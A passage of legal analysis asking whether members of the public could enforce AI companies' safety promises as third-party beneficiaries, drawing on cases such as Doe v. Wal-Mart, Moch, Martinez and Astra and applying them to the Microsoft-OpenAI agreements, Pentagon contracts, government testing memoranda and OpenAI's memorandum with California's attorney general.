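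This reading is open to dispute, because "will undertake" looks like the language of a promise. Adams Drafting's *Wal-Mart Case Raises Issue of Categories of Contract Language* treats the case as a drafting problem. But the commercial setting supports the court's reading. A factory owner has little reason to bargain for inspections of its own factory, especially unannounced ones, so it is hard to read the paragraph as a promise by Wal-Mart to the suppliers.

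The workers argued in the alternative that they were beneficiaries of the suppliers' promises to maintain decent conditions. But they were suing Wal-Mart, which had received those promises, and under California law a donee beneficiary can recover only from the party that made the promise. Gould noted a possible exception where the promisee already owes the beneficiary money, but the workers had not alleged such a debt.

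Their other theories did not depend on being intended beneficiaries:

- **Joint employment.** The workers said that Wal-Mart was effectively their employer alongside the factories. The court looked for day-to-day control over their work and found only ordinary purchasing terms, such as deadlines, quality and price.
- **Negligence.** They said that Wal-Mart had carelessly failed to protect them, and framed this claim in four ways. All four failed because Wal-Mart owed them no duty to monitor the suppliers or prevent the mistreatment. The court regarded any inspections that Wal-Mart did carry out as gratuitous, so they did not create a duty either.
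- **Unjust enrichment.** They said that Wal-Mart had profited unfairly from their mistreatment. The court found the connection between a retailer and its suppliers' employees too remote to make Wal-Mart hand over its profits.

The main theory might have succeeded if the contract had been worded differently. It could have stated, under a heading such as "Wal-Mart's obligations", that Wal-Mart "shall inspect every factory twice a year without notice", and set a penalty for missed inspections. That would have created a duty, but perhaps one owed only to the suppliers, who would have preferred not to be inspected. The workers would also have needed some indication that the duty was meant to benefit them, ideally a sentence allowing them to enforce it.

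### Usage policies and supplier terms

AI companies commonly require customers to accept a usage policy that forbids uses such as fraud and the creation of malicious software, and they usually reserve the right to suspend customers who break it. Suppose a customer uses a model to defraud pensioners, and the AI company ignores repeated warnings. A pensioner who sued the company for failing to enforce its policy would face the same difficulties as the factory workers. The customer made the promise to the company, and the company's right to suspend the customer does not oblige it to do so. The pensioner might be a beneficiary of the customer's promise, but the customer is already liable for fraud, so a contract claim would add little.

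The resemblance is even closer when an AI company imposes a code of conduct on its own suppliers, some of which employ people to label data or review disturbing material. If a supplier mistreats these workers, they are in almost the same position as the workers in *Doe* and would need to show that the AI company itself had promised to do something for them.

The comparison fails for the example clause because the AI company made the promise, as the factories did in *Doe*, and the workers did not sue the factories. The same is true when a hospital or a bank buys access to a model and requires the developer to test each new version. An outsider who sues the developer is at least suing the party that made the promise, and a term that the developer "shall test" is plainly a duty. The remaining question is whether the parties intended the outsider to benefit and to be able to sue. The public has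 a weaker case on that point than the factory workers, who belonged to a definite group that the code was expressly meant to protect.

An AI company that runs its model on its own servers also has more control than Wal-Mart, which did not direct the daily work of the factories it bought from. The AI company can cut off a dangerous customer at any time. This greater control might help a victim who sues for negligence, since Wal-Mart owed no duty partly because it lacked control. It matters much less to a contract claim, which depends on what the company promised.

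### What Microsoft and OpenAI promised each other

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. Their contract defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". Only OpenAI's board could declare that the company had achieved AGI, and Microsoft would then risk losing access to later models, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. The contract also barred Microsoft from using OpenAI's research to develop its own AGI.

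These terms only limited what OpenAI had to share and what Microsoft could do with it. OpenAI did not promise Microsoft that it would use AGI safely. A member of the public might argue that the terms were for everyone's benefit because they kept the most powerful technology with an organisation whose mission was to benefit all of humanity, but the lack of a safety promise weakens that argument. Commercial motives also became more prominent. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, cites a report that a 2023 agreement tied AGI to systems capable of generating about $100 billion in profits for early investors.

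The companies signed a new agreement in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured, and amended it in April 2026. The table lists the main terms from OpenAI's published summaries (2025, 2026).

| October 2025 term | Who owes it to whom | April 2026 announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails" | OpenAI owes Microsoft the licence; the summary does not specify who must provide the guardrails | The licence continues but is no longer exclusive; no mention of guardrails |
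| Verification by an independent expert panel if OpenAI declares AGI | OpenAI to Microsoft | No mention |
| Limits on computing power if Microsoft uses OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before OpenAI declares it | Microsoft to OpenAI | No mention |
| Revenue sharing until the panel verifies AGI | Each to the other | Only OpenAI pays, through 2030, regardless of its technical progress and up to a cap |
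| Purchase of a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services | OpenAI to Microsoft | No mention |

"Appropriate safety guardrails" is the only express safety term in either summary. If Microsoft promised OpenAI that it would maintain guardrails on the models it licensed, someone hurt by a model without them could try to sue Microsoft as a beneficiary of that promise. But the guardrails may instead be a condition of the licence. OpenAI could then withhold a model or end Microsoft's access to it, much as Wal-Mart could cancel a supplier's orders, but Microsoft would owe nothing to the people the guardrails protect. "Appropriate" is also vague unless the full contract sets a standard or names someone to decide what is appropriate.

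The limits on computing power applied only when Microsoft used OpenAI's technology. They could slow the development of very large models, which might make the public safer, but their more obvious purpose was to stop Microsoft from overtaking OpenAI with OpenAI's own work. The expert panel resembles the outside laboratory in the example clause, but it had to decide whether a system counted as AGI, not whether the system was dangerous. Its decision affected how long some of Microsoft's rights lasted.

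It is unclear how many of these terms survive. In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft stated jointly that the October terms had not changed. Two months later they announced the amendment, at least their third revision since the start of 2025 according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026). Willison concludes that the AGI clause is dead because OpenAI's payments no longer depend on its technical progress. That is reasonable for the payments, but an amendment normally leaves unchanged terms in force, so the guardrails may still be in the contract.

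The forum post *OpenAI-Microsoft partnership* refers to the companies' joint Deployment Safety Board, which the two summaries do not mention. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in 2024 that he had heard Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without the board's approval. If the contract required that approval, OpenAI could have complained of a breach, but a user in India would have had to find out about the requirement and then show that it was for users' benefit.

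Outsiders have found it easier to attack the partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI than to enforce it. In *Bryant et al v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025), ChatGPT subscribers allege that a "secretive agreement" between the companies inflated the price of their subscriptions. Because they are bringing an antitrust claim, they don't need to show that either company intended the agreement to benefit them.

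### A public purpose without a public claim

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation controlled by its non-profit foundation. A public benefit corporation names one or more public benefits in its certificate of incorporation, the founding document that Delaware courts treat as a contract among the shareholders. Since OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, everyone on Earth may seem to be an intended beneficiary of that contract.

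Section 365 of Delaware's corporation statute requires directors of a public benefit corporation to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its certificate. But this requirement does not give directors a duty to people because they have an interest in the public benefit or are affected by the company's conduct. A director who gives too little weight to the public's safety may have failed the shareholders or the company, but has not breached a duty to the public.

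Even shareholders would find it hard to enforce the balancing requirement. A director satisfies it by making an informed and disinterested decision, unless the decision is one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Under section 367, those who sue to enforce the requirement must together own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if the company is listed on a national stock exchange, at least $2 million worth of shares if that is less.

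Microsoft's stake of roughly 27% in OpenAI was worth about $135 billion in October 2025, which implies that the whole company was worth about $500 billion. At that price, a 2% stake would have cost about $10 billion. Microsoft could meet the 2% threshold alone, but its financial reasons for not suing over a contract also apply to suing over OpenAI's purpose. A stock market listing would let much smaller investors sue, but only as shareholders. Some companies represent the public interest by other means, such as the trust that elects directors at Anthropic, another AI developer.

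A public benefit corporation can still sign a contract that gives outsiders rights. Section 365 only prevents the corporation's public purpose from creating a duty to them by itself. That purpose could also serve as evidence in a dispute over a separate contract. If a company exists partly to protect humanity from dangerous AI, it is more plausible that it accepted the example clause partly to protect the public, though the investor's motives might still be entirely financial.

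### Authors who say they are beneficiaries

People outside AI companies' contracts have already claimed to be beneficiaries of them in a copyright dispute. Three writers, Catherine Denial, Steven Schwartz and Ian McDowell, sued OpenAI and Microsoft in a federal court in California on June 30, 2025. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Denial v. OpenAI Complaint (PDF)* (2025), they allege that the companies used texts other than books, including scholarly and journalistic work, that were downloaded from pirate libraries or scraped from the internet. One of their eleven claims is for breach of contract as third-party beneficiaries, which they brought only on behalf of authors who had not registered their copyrights.

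ChatGPT Is Eating the World does not identify the contract behind the claim, and its page on the case lists the complaint but no ruling on the beneficiary theory. The most natural candidate is the terms of use of a website that published the authors' work. If those terms prohibit scraping and OpenAI accepted them, OpenAI made a promise to the website, and the authors are outsiders who would benefit if OpenAI kept it. A *Class Action Complaint* over the training of Sora, OpenAI's video model, similarly alleges that YouTube's terms of service "were intended to protect" the people who upload videos.

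On this reading, the authors have chosen the right defendant, unlike the workers in *Doe*, and they are easier to identify than the victims of a future AI accident. They would still have to overcome any exclusion clause in the terms and show that the website prohibited scraping partly for their sake, not just to protect its servers and advertising income.

The contract claim could help authors with unregistered works because US law generally requires them to register a work before suing for infringement. But federal copyright law displaces state-law claims that protect rights equivalent to copyright. A judge could dismiss the contract claim on that ground without deciding whether the authors are intended beneficiaries.

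## Promises to governments and the claims of the public

A government is supposed to act for the people it governs, so it usually has a better motive than an investor for demanding a safety promise from an AI company. American courts nevertheless presume that members of the public are not intended beneficiaries of a government contract and cannot enforce it unless it shows that the parties wanted them to.

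The presumption exists because almost every government contract is meant to benefit the public. A city hires a company to pave a road for everyone who drives on it. If that purpose were enough to give someone the right to sue, any driver could sue over a late delivery of asphalt. Courts therefore require more than a public purpose, but they disagree about what else is needed.

### The burnt warehouse

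The classic explanation comes from Cardozo (1928), in *Moch Co. v. Rensselaer Water Co.*, a unanimous decision of New York's highest court. A water company had contracted with the city of Rensselaer to supply water to homes, factories, public buildings and fire hydrants. The city paid $42.50 a year for each hydrant. A fire spread from one building to a nearby warehouse and destroyed it. The warehouse's owner, the H.R. Moch Company, said the water company had received prompt notice of the fire and had the equipment to provide enough pressure to stop it, but failed to do so.

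Cardozo began with the rule that a city has no legal duty to protect its inhabitants from fire. Keeping Fox's promise in *Lawrence v Fox* would have paid off a debt, but Rensselaer owed Moch nothing. Moch could therefore sue only if the contract showed that the water company meant to be liable to individuals as well as to the city. The benefit to them had to be "primary and immediate" enough to suggest that the company had accepted a duty to compensate them for losing it. New York's modern test, under which the businesses that sued over the transit strike lost, uses much the same language.

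He found no such intention. The contract promised water to homes and factories for the benefit of private customers, but it treated the hydrants as a service to the city itself. He also thought it improbable that any company would agree, for $42.50 a hydrant, to pay for every building that burned for lack of water, "though the whole city is laid low". Under New York law at the time, a person who carelessly started a fire owed damages only to the owner of the first building, so a water company liable to every owner would have owed more for failing to put the fire out than the person who started it.

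Cardozo did not rule out all suits by the public. He distinguished earlier cases in which New Yorkers had enforced contracts made by their cities. In these cases, a water company had agreed to a schedule of rates for private customers, street railways had agreed to carry passengers for a stated fare, and two contractors on public works had agreed to take over the city's own liabilities. Cardozo thought the parties to all these contracts intended to compensate individuals. That intent is easy to see in the public works contracts but less so in a list of fares. Perhaps the size of the claims better explains the fare and rate cases, since an overcharged passenger loses a few cents and the company has the money.

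A promise to test AI models resembles the hydrant contract because it guards against harm that someone else may cause, and the possible losses far exceed what the company receives for making it. But the water company had no part in starting the fire, whereas an AI company supplies the model that the criminals use. Cardozo considered that kind of difference important to a negligence claim, but it does not show that the AI company agreed to compensate anyone.

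### The jobs in the old jail

Moch was one of an indefinite number of people whom a fire might have harmed. The plaintiffs in a California case belonged to a much more definite group but still lost. In 1969, three companies agreed with the US Department of Labor to turn a vacant jail in Los Angeles into factories. They also agreed to train 1,600 disadvantaged residents of East Los Angeles and employ each for at least a year. The government promised about $2.75 million and paid about $1.25 million. According to the complaint, the companies provided only 276 jobs and wrongfully ended 229 of them.

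The residents sued on behalf of a class of no more than 2,017 people, all of whom the government had certified as eligible. They asked for a year's minimum wages and $1,000 in lost training for each missing job. The Supreme Court of California rejected their claim by four votes to three in *Martinez v. Socoma Companies, Inc.* (1974). Chief Justice Wright accepted that the government meant these residents to benefit. But he concluded that they were not creditor beneficiaries, because the government did not owe them jobs. Nor were they donee beneficiaries, because the government was not making them a gift but using the jobs to improve the neighbourhood as a whole.

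Wright also relied on two contract terms. One sent factual disputes to a government official, with an appeal to the Secretary of Labor. The other required a company to refund part of its payment for each job it failed to provide. For Socoma, the largest employer of the three, the refund was about $1,460 a job, while the residents wanted $5,550. Wright reasoned that the companies had bargained for limited liability and that the government might have offered it to attract them.

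Justice Burke, writing for the three dissenters, thought the jobs were an end in themselves. The contracts specified who was to receive them, what they would pay and how the workers could buy shares in their employer. In his view, a promise to hire certified residents of one neighbourhood was not a promise to "the public". He added that the refund terms did not expressly make refunds the only remedy, and that the government's right to sue did not prevent the residents from suing too.

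Prince sides with the dissent on the main point. He argues that the majority had the order of benefits backwards, because the neighbourhood could gain only through the jobs that individual residents received. He thinks the argument from the refund terms is better but still weak, since the parties probably never thought about suits by residents. He seems right about who benefited. The refund terms are harder to dismiss, because a company that has agreed to pay back $1,460 for a job it fails to provide has some reason to expect not to owe someone else nearly four times as much.

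Wright said that a government may write a contract that expressly gives a specified class of people a right to the benefits, or to damages in place of them. The residents lost partly because the government had not done so.

### What section 313 forbids

The Restatement has a separate provision for government contracts, section 313, whose text Prince reprints. Its first part applies the ordinary rules, including section 302, to contracts with a government. They give way only where they would contravene the policy of the law that authorised the contract or that prescribes remedies for breaking it. The second part deals with a company that promises a government to do something for the public. The company is not liable to a member of the public for consequential damages, with two exceptions:

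- The terms of the promise provide for that liability.
- The government is itself liable to the member of the public for the damages, and a direct suit against the company is consistent with the contract and with the policy of the law behind it.

Consequential damages compensate for losses caused by a broken promise, rather than for the value of what was promised. If a warehouse burns down because promised water never reached a hydrant, the consequential loss is the warehouse, even though the water was worth very little.

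*Third-Party Beneficiaries of Government Contracts*, a 2022 student note in the *Michigan Law Review*, opens with a 1934 Michigan case that fits the exception for express terms. The city of Detroit let the Ford Motor Company build a water tunnel, and Ford promised to pay for any damage to private property. When the work badly damaged a building, its owners sued Ford and won. The exception for government liability covers contractors who take over a city's responsibilities, like those in the public works cases that Cardozo distinguished. This exception would rarely help someone harmed by an AI model, because the government would seldom owe her damages for failing to keep the model off the market.

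### Suing for performance

Section 313 does not mention suits for performance, which ask a court to make the company do what it promised. Its predecessor, section 145 of the first Restatement, was also about compensation. Read literally, then, section 313 leaves suits for performance to the ordinary test in section 302. The citizen who wants a court to order an AI company to test its model would seem better placed than the patient who wants damages for her injuries.

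The official commentary makes this less promising. A draft that Wright quotes in *Martinez* describes individual members of the public as incidental beneficiaries "unless a different intention is manifested", and does not limit that description to claims for damages. A citizen would therefore still have to find something in the contract showing that the public, or some part of it, was entitled to performance.

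Courts have not settled how far the distinction goes. *Third-Party Beneficiaries of Government Contracts* describes a 1999 Wisconsin case, *Sussex Tool & Supply v. Mainline Sewer & Water*, in which a construction company had promised a city to keep vehicle access open to businesses along its route. The company didn't, and one business sued for lost profits. The court agreed that the access term was meant to benefit such businesses but, applying section 313, dismissed the claim because the business sought economic damages rather than an injunction and the contract provided for no such damages. The reasoning suggests that the same business might have obtained an order to reopen the road.

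A federal court in Massachusetts took a stricter approach in *Speleos v. BAC Home Loans* (2010). Homeowners who wanted to undo the sale of their home and obtain an injunction relied on an agreement between their loan servicer and Fannie Mae, the government-backed mortgage company. The judge applied section 313 against them but left out the words "consequential damages". A few months earlier, a federal court in California had allowed borrowers to rely on the same form of agreement.

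The Massachusetts reading is hard to reconcile with the text. If the drafters had wanted to bar all claims by the public, they would not have needed to specify one kind of damages. It is also sensible to treat orders to perform differently from damages, because an order costs a company only what it has already agreed to spend, plus the cost of the lawsuit. But an order can disrupt a government's plans at least as much as an award of damages can. For example, an official may have excused a late test in return for something more useful, such as stronger protection of the model's weights, and a court that ordered the test anyway would undo that bargain.

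The residents in *Martinez* might also have done better under the newer text. Their lost wages were the value of the promised jobs, which is arguably not a consequential loss. But Wright thought their claim failed under the ordinary rules too, so the newer wording alone would not have changed his mind.

### Contracts that repeat a statute

The other limit in section 313, on suits that would contravene the policy of a law, matters more for federal contracts. The leading example is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Astra USA, Inc. v. Santa Clara County* (2011). A federal statute caps the prices that drug manufacturers may charge certain hospitals and clinics, most of which treat poor patients. Manufacturers sign a standard agreement with the Department of Health and Human Services, promising to respect the caps. They must sign if they want Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people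 on low incomes, to cover their drugs.

Santa Clara County, which ran several of the clinics, sued Astra and eight other manufacturers for overcharging. The county had an unusually strong claim to be an intended beneficiary, because the agreements existed only to provide the discounts and specifically named the clinics as recipients. A federal appeals court let the suit proceed, partly because private suits would help the government enforce the agreements.

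The Supreme Court reversed that decision without dissent. Justice Ginsburg pointed out that the statute gave the clinics no right to sue, as the county conceded. The agreements had no negotiable terms and only recorded each manufacturer's consent to obey the statute. Letting the clinics sue on the agreements would therefore give them the right that Congress had withheld. She also feared that thousands of clinics might bring uncoordinated suits over a complicated price formula that the department applied nationwide.

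Congress had also barred the department from revealing individual manufacturers' prices. Ginsburg inferred that Congress could not have expected clinics to sue, because without those prices they could not have told whether anyone had overcharged them. The secrecy thus counted as evidence against private enforcement, even though it also made official enforcement harder for the public to check.

The county's best argument was that the department was doing its job badly. Government inspectors had reported weak oversight and estimated that clinics overpaid by $3.9 million in one month of 2005. Ginsburg answered that Congress had responded in 2010 by ordering refunds, penalties and a formal complaints procedure, without authorizing the clinics to sue. The complaints procedure did not yet exist when she wrote her opinion.

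*Astra* did not decide whether outsiders could enforce a federal contract that went beyond the statute and expressly gave them that right. In a footnote, Ginsburg left open whether an agency may authorise outsiders to sue. As SCOTUSblog noted before the decision, the drug agreements had no term allowing a clinic or any other beneficiary to enforce them.

### When members of the public have won

Tenants in subsidised housing have had some of the clearest successes. In *Zigas v. Superior Court* (1981), the owners of a San Francisco apartment building had a federally insured mortgage of more than $5 million. In return for the insurance, they had agreed with the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) to charge no more than the rents it approved. The tenants alleged that the owners had collected more than $2 million above those limits. The California Court of Appeal let the tenants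 sue as third-party beneficiaries. Prince reports that the court thought the limits "obviously" protected tenants from arbitrary increases and not the government as insurer of the mortgage.

A federal appeals court in Chicago reached a similar result the same year in *Holbrook v. Pitt*. HUD had argued that the tenants were not the main beneficiaries of a programme to help them pay their rent. The judges replied that, if so, it was hard to see what justified a programme costing billions of dollars.

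Other federal courts disagreed. In *Falzarano v. United States* (1979), the judges called low-income tenants the prime beneficiaries of the housing statute but said they were not intended beneficiaries of the contracts made under it. The judges thought rent controls served mainly to keep the projects solvent, so that the government would not have to pay out on the mortgages. In *Perry v. Housing Authority of Charleston* (1981), tenants who complained of lead paint, rats and crumbling floors also lost.

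Several features set the winning tenants apart. A court could identify them from their leases, and each benefited directly through lower rent. In *Zigas*, they also wanted their own money back, so the landlord's liability could not exceed what it had wrongly collected. The losing tenants in *Perry* were also identifiable and stood to benefit directly, which suggests that the outcome also depended on how much weight the judges gave to the government's own interest.

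The later case of *Price v. Pierce* (1987) shows how narrowly a court may define the group. A developer near Chicago had promised HUD to reserve 40% of the units in a building for subsidised tenants, but cut the share to 20%. People who had applied for the missing units sued. The court held that they could not enforce the promise, although tenants already living in the building could have, because applicants were more numerous and none of them could be sure of getting a unit.

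A government contract can also work like a private one. In *Redarowicz v. Ohlendorf*, an Illinois case from 1982, a city agreed not to take a builder to court over building code violations, and the builder promised to repair a particular house. The owner of the house could enforce the promise. The 2025 California agreement is similar in that OpenAI made promises to a public official who could have opposed its restructuring, but the Illinois contract concerned one house and listed the repairs.

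It is unclear how many of the housing cases would survive *Astra*, since a landlord could argue that its agreement with HUD merely repeats federal rules. In 2015, four Supreme Court justices wrote that the modern law of intended beneficiaries "does not generally apply" to contracts between private parties and the government. No majority joined that part of the opinion, but it shows how far the stricter view has spread since Cardozo's hydrant case.

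### Is the stricter rule justified?

The usual defence of the rule is that companies would otherwise face unlimited liability. The Michigan note argues that private contracts carry the same danger. In an example it takes from Eisenberg, a vendor fails to deliver a part to a manufacturer, which then fails to deliver goods to a retailer. If everyone further down the chain could sue the vendor, its liability would be ruinous, even though no government is involved. Courts handle such cases with the ordinary test, so the note argues that government contracts don't need a special one.

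That answer overlooks how the ordinary test works. The test separates the retailer from a true beneficiary by asking whom the parties wanted to help. In a contract for hydrants or roads, they wanted to help everyone in the city, so every resident would pass. A further filter is necessary for promises of that kind, but much less so when the contract itself limits the group, as in *Martinez*. Prince would confine the presumption against outsiders to true public services, such as mass transit and water for firefighting, which seems the most defensible place for it.

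Companies might also charge governments more if the public could sue them, and taxpayers would pay the difference. This is a good argument against the claim in *Moch*, because the owner of a warehouse knows what it contains and can insure it, while a water company would have to guess the value of a whole city. But the Michigan note describes an opposite distortion, in which companies that do not expect anyone to enforce a contract can bid less than it would cost to perform, win the work and then break their promises. Part of what taxpayers save then comes from getting less than they were promised. A right to performance would raise these bids only to what an honest company would bid, whereas a right to unlimited damages might raise every bid.

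The strongest objection to public suits is that they give control over enforcement to individual residents, who are accountable to no one. An elected government may decide that a broken promise is not worth enforcing, or trade it for something better, and voters can remove officials who choose badly. The Michigan note replies that governments often lack the will to enforce promises against powerful companies, and gives Detroit's hockey and basketball arena as an example. The city contributed more than $320 million, and its development agency obtained a promise that Detroiters would make up at least 51% of the construction workforce, but the contractors missed that target. The family behind the project controlled 60% of the properties in the central business district near the arena, and its companies were the city's fourth-largest employer.

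The note adds that a government's aims change with elections, so outsiders may be the only people who will hold a company to the original bargain. But elections also count against outside enforcement, because people elect new governments to do different things, and a right that survived every change of policy would let one administration bind the next through its contracts. A better argument for outside enforcement is that a government which changes its mind can amend the contract openly. When officials ignore a breach instead, voters may never hear about it, and the political remedy that the rule relies on doesn't work.

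Courts also say, as Cardozo did, that a government owes its citizens no prior duty to provide the service. The note replies with Lawrence v. Fox, the case where the doctrine originated. Holly's debt to Lawrence came from gambling, so Lawrence could not have sued him for it in a New York court. Fox's promise gave Lawrence a legal right he had not had before. A promise meant as a gift likewise gives a donee beneficiary a new right. The absence of a prior duty may be evidence of what the parties intended, but it is hardly a reason to reject the claim.

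The note proposes that, instead of applying section 313, judges ask who stands to gain from performance, whether the outsider would otherwise have no remedy, and what remedy the outsider wants. An outsider would have a strong case if the government has no financial interest in performance and the suit asks only for performance or the return of money. If the outsider sought consequential damages, the judge would also ask whether the parties could foresee that kind of harm to that plaintiff. The Supreme Court's result in *Astra* would stand, because Congress had provided a formal procedure for complaints.

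This works well for construction jobs and rents but is less reassuring for dangerous technology. If a state obtained the promise in the example clause and the company released an untested model, the patient injured by the attack on her hospital could argue that everyone foresaw exactly this harm, and so could thousands of other patients. Foreseeability limits the kinds of harm for which a company must pay, but not the number of people it must pay, which was Cardozo's concern.

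Under the existing rule, her claim for damages would fail unless the contract provided for them. The citizen who wanted the model tested would avoid the express bar in section 313 but would still have to show that the state intended people like him to be able to enforce the promise. If a statute already required the same test and left enforcement to officials, the company could also invoke *Astra*.

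### The Pentagon's contracts

The AI agreements that governments have signed give the public even less basis for a claim. The table covers the main ones in the United States and Britain.

| Agreement | Is it binding? | Is the text public? | Could an outsider plausibly sue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2026 agreement with the Pentagon | Yes | Only extracts that OpenAI published | Hardly; the main limits bind the government |
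| 2025 Pentagon contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI | Yes | Largely not | Not without a term that protects outsiders |
| 2024 US testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | Doubtful | No; the government announced their main points | Very unlikely |
| 2025 UK memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI | No | Yes | No |

In the summer of 2025, the US Department of Defense gave the four developers contracts worth up to $200 million each. These are procurement contracts that exchange money for services, so they are plainly binding. Early in 2026, OpenAI reached a further agreement to supply its models for classified work and published some of the language. The extracts allow the department to use the models for all lawful purposes. They also place restrictions on using them to direct autonomous weapons and to conduct domestic surveillance of Americans.

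That restriction is a promise by the government to OpenAI, so the roles are the opposite of those in *Moch* and *Martinez*. An American who feared surveillance might seem to be the person it protects, but enforcing it would mean suing the United States, which nobody can do without its consent. Congress has consented to contract claims for money, but the courts that hear them do not ordinarily order the government to perform, so they would offer little to someone who wanted the surveillance to stop.

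The wording causes further difficulty because the extracts tie the restrictions to existing law and policy, for instance by barring the models from directing weapons where the rules already require human control. A court could say, as in *Astra*, that a suit on the contract was really a suit to enforce those rules. People are better off using any claim that a statute or the Constitution gives them against unlawful surveillance. If they have none, a contract that refers back to the same law is unlikely to give them one. Because the work is classified, they would also probably never learn of a breach.

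OpenAI could complain to the department about a breach, but the department is a major customer. When Anthropic refused in early 2026 to give up its own restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, the administration ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. Other suppliers therefore have a reason to overlook smaller breaches. The Michigan note's argument about promisees who lack the will to enforce applies here too, although the promisee is a company rather than a government.

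### Testing agreements

The agreements with government testers look more like the example clause, because in them developers make promises about safety. In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release, so that it could test them and suggest improvements.

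The institute called the documents memoranda of understanding. Officials often use that name for statements of intent that neither side can enforce, though a court would look at the terms as well as the title. Even if the memoranda are binding, a promise of access is much weaker than the example clause. As announced, the terms let the government test a model but do not require the company to wait for the results or act on them. The factory workers in *Doe v. Wal-Mart* lost because a right to inspect did not create a duty to inspect. Under the memoranda, the right to test belongs to the government, so a citizen who wanted a test would have to persuade the institute to carry one out.

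A member of the public could at most ask a court to order the company to give the institute the promised access. Section 313 does not expressly forbid such a suit for performance. But access benefits the institute first, and the public gains only if the institute finds a problem and the company fixes it. A judge who thought the East Los Angeles residents too remote from a promise of jobs would readily find the public too remote from a promise of access.

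Britain has been more open, and the documents it has published show that the public cannot enforce them. The government published memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025 that set out plans for cooperation, including with its AI Security Institute, and did not create binding obligations. The Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 is generally more favorable to third parties than American law, since it has no equivalent of the presumption in section 313. But it lets them enforce only a term of a contract, and the memoranda are not contracts.

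Ordinary purchases of AI by local governments may offer the public more. Suppose a city buys a system to help decide applications for housing benefit, and the developer promises that the system will pass every doubtful case to a human official. An applicant whom the system wrongly turns down is easy to identify and would gain directly from the promise, like the tenants in *Zigas*. She could ask for the promised human review rather than compensation for everything she lost by going without the money. The developer would still argue that the city, which has its own duties to applicants, is the right party to complain. A sentence in the contract giving applicants the right to demand the review would answer most of that argument and place very little burden on the developer.

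## OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general

Governments and AI companies keep most of their agreements at least partly secret, but one between OpenAI and California is public in full and contains several promises about safety. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, entered into the *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated October 27, "on behalf of the People of the State of California", so it is a good test of whether any of those people could enforce such a promise.

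### Why California had a say

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. In December 2024, it proposed turning the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation that the non-profit would not control. A charity's assets must serve its charitable purpose, and state attorneys general enforce that duty. OpenAI's non-profit is a Delaware corporation with assets in California, so the attorneys general of both states could have sued to block the plan.

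The restructuring also threatened to reduce the attorneys general's authority. Not For Private Gain (2025) warned them that they could supervise the non-profit's board but not the directors of a public benefit corporation. Shareholders could sue, but there was no reported case of them enforcing such a company's public purpose.

By May 2025, OpenAI had agreed that the non-profit would keep control, but it rejected much of the criticism of its restructuring. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI told Bonta that a petition from non-profits, labour leaders and foundations contained "serious misconceptions". Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* reports that OpenAI also told him its non-profit governance had put off many potential investors. In their October agreement, OpenAI accepted a list of terms, and Bonta agreed in paragraph 22 not to object to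 the restructuring as long as OpenAI's information was accurate and complete.

That exchange is the consideration that the White House commitments lacked. The title "memorandum of understanding" counts against enforcement, but under the document, disputes go to a court, and its signatories state that they have authority to bind their parties. OpenAI could point out that the terms appear under the heading "Representations", and that some describe the new structure without promising anything. But the words "It is therefore agreed" come directly below that heading, so a judge would probably find a contract.

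The only OpenAI entity the agreement defines as a party is the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation controls OpenAI Group, the public benefit corporation that runs the business. Because OpenAI Group is not a party, many of the terms are promises by the Foundation about what OpenAI Group will do. If OpenAI Group doesn't do it, the Foundation is the natural defendant.

### What the memorandum requires on safety

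Under paragraph 8, the company's certificate of incorporation must require its directors to consider only the mission when they deal with safety and security, and they "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". For those decisions, this replaces the balancing of interests that Delaware law normally requires of a public benefit corporation's directors.

Fortune (2026) quotes a scholar, Ebrahim, who thinks it will be hard to hold the boards accountable for safety because the mission, that AGI should benefit all of humanity, does not explicitly mention safety. Paragraph 8 partly addresses this problem, since it applies to safety decisions whatever the mission's wording. But it only governs what directors may consider, so a director who sincerely believes that an early release will benefit humanity can vote for one without breaking the rule.

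Paragraphs 9 and 11 concern the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the Foundation's board. The committee can require the company to reduce a risk and can halt a release, even if the model's risk is below OpenAI's thresholds. The company and the Foundation must also sign a separate contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee's chair, the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the company but can attend all its board meetings.

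Paragraph 4 requires the company to publish the OpenAI Charter, which "describes the principles the PBC [public benefit corporation] will use to execute the Mission". In the Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) treats paragraph 4 as renewing this promise, and quotes a lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office who called the Charter "one of the key concessions".

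Paragraph 4 clearly requires only publication, although "will use" suggests that the company must also follow the principles. The paragraph also identifies the Charter by its web address without fixing a version, so OpenAI might argue that it can change the text. Not For Private Gain acknowledges that the pledge would legally bind the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, and it is not there. In June 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that its work was guided by five "core principles" from a different document.

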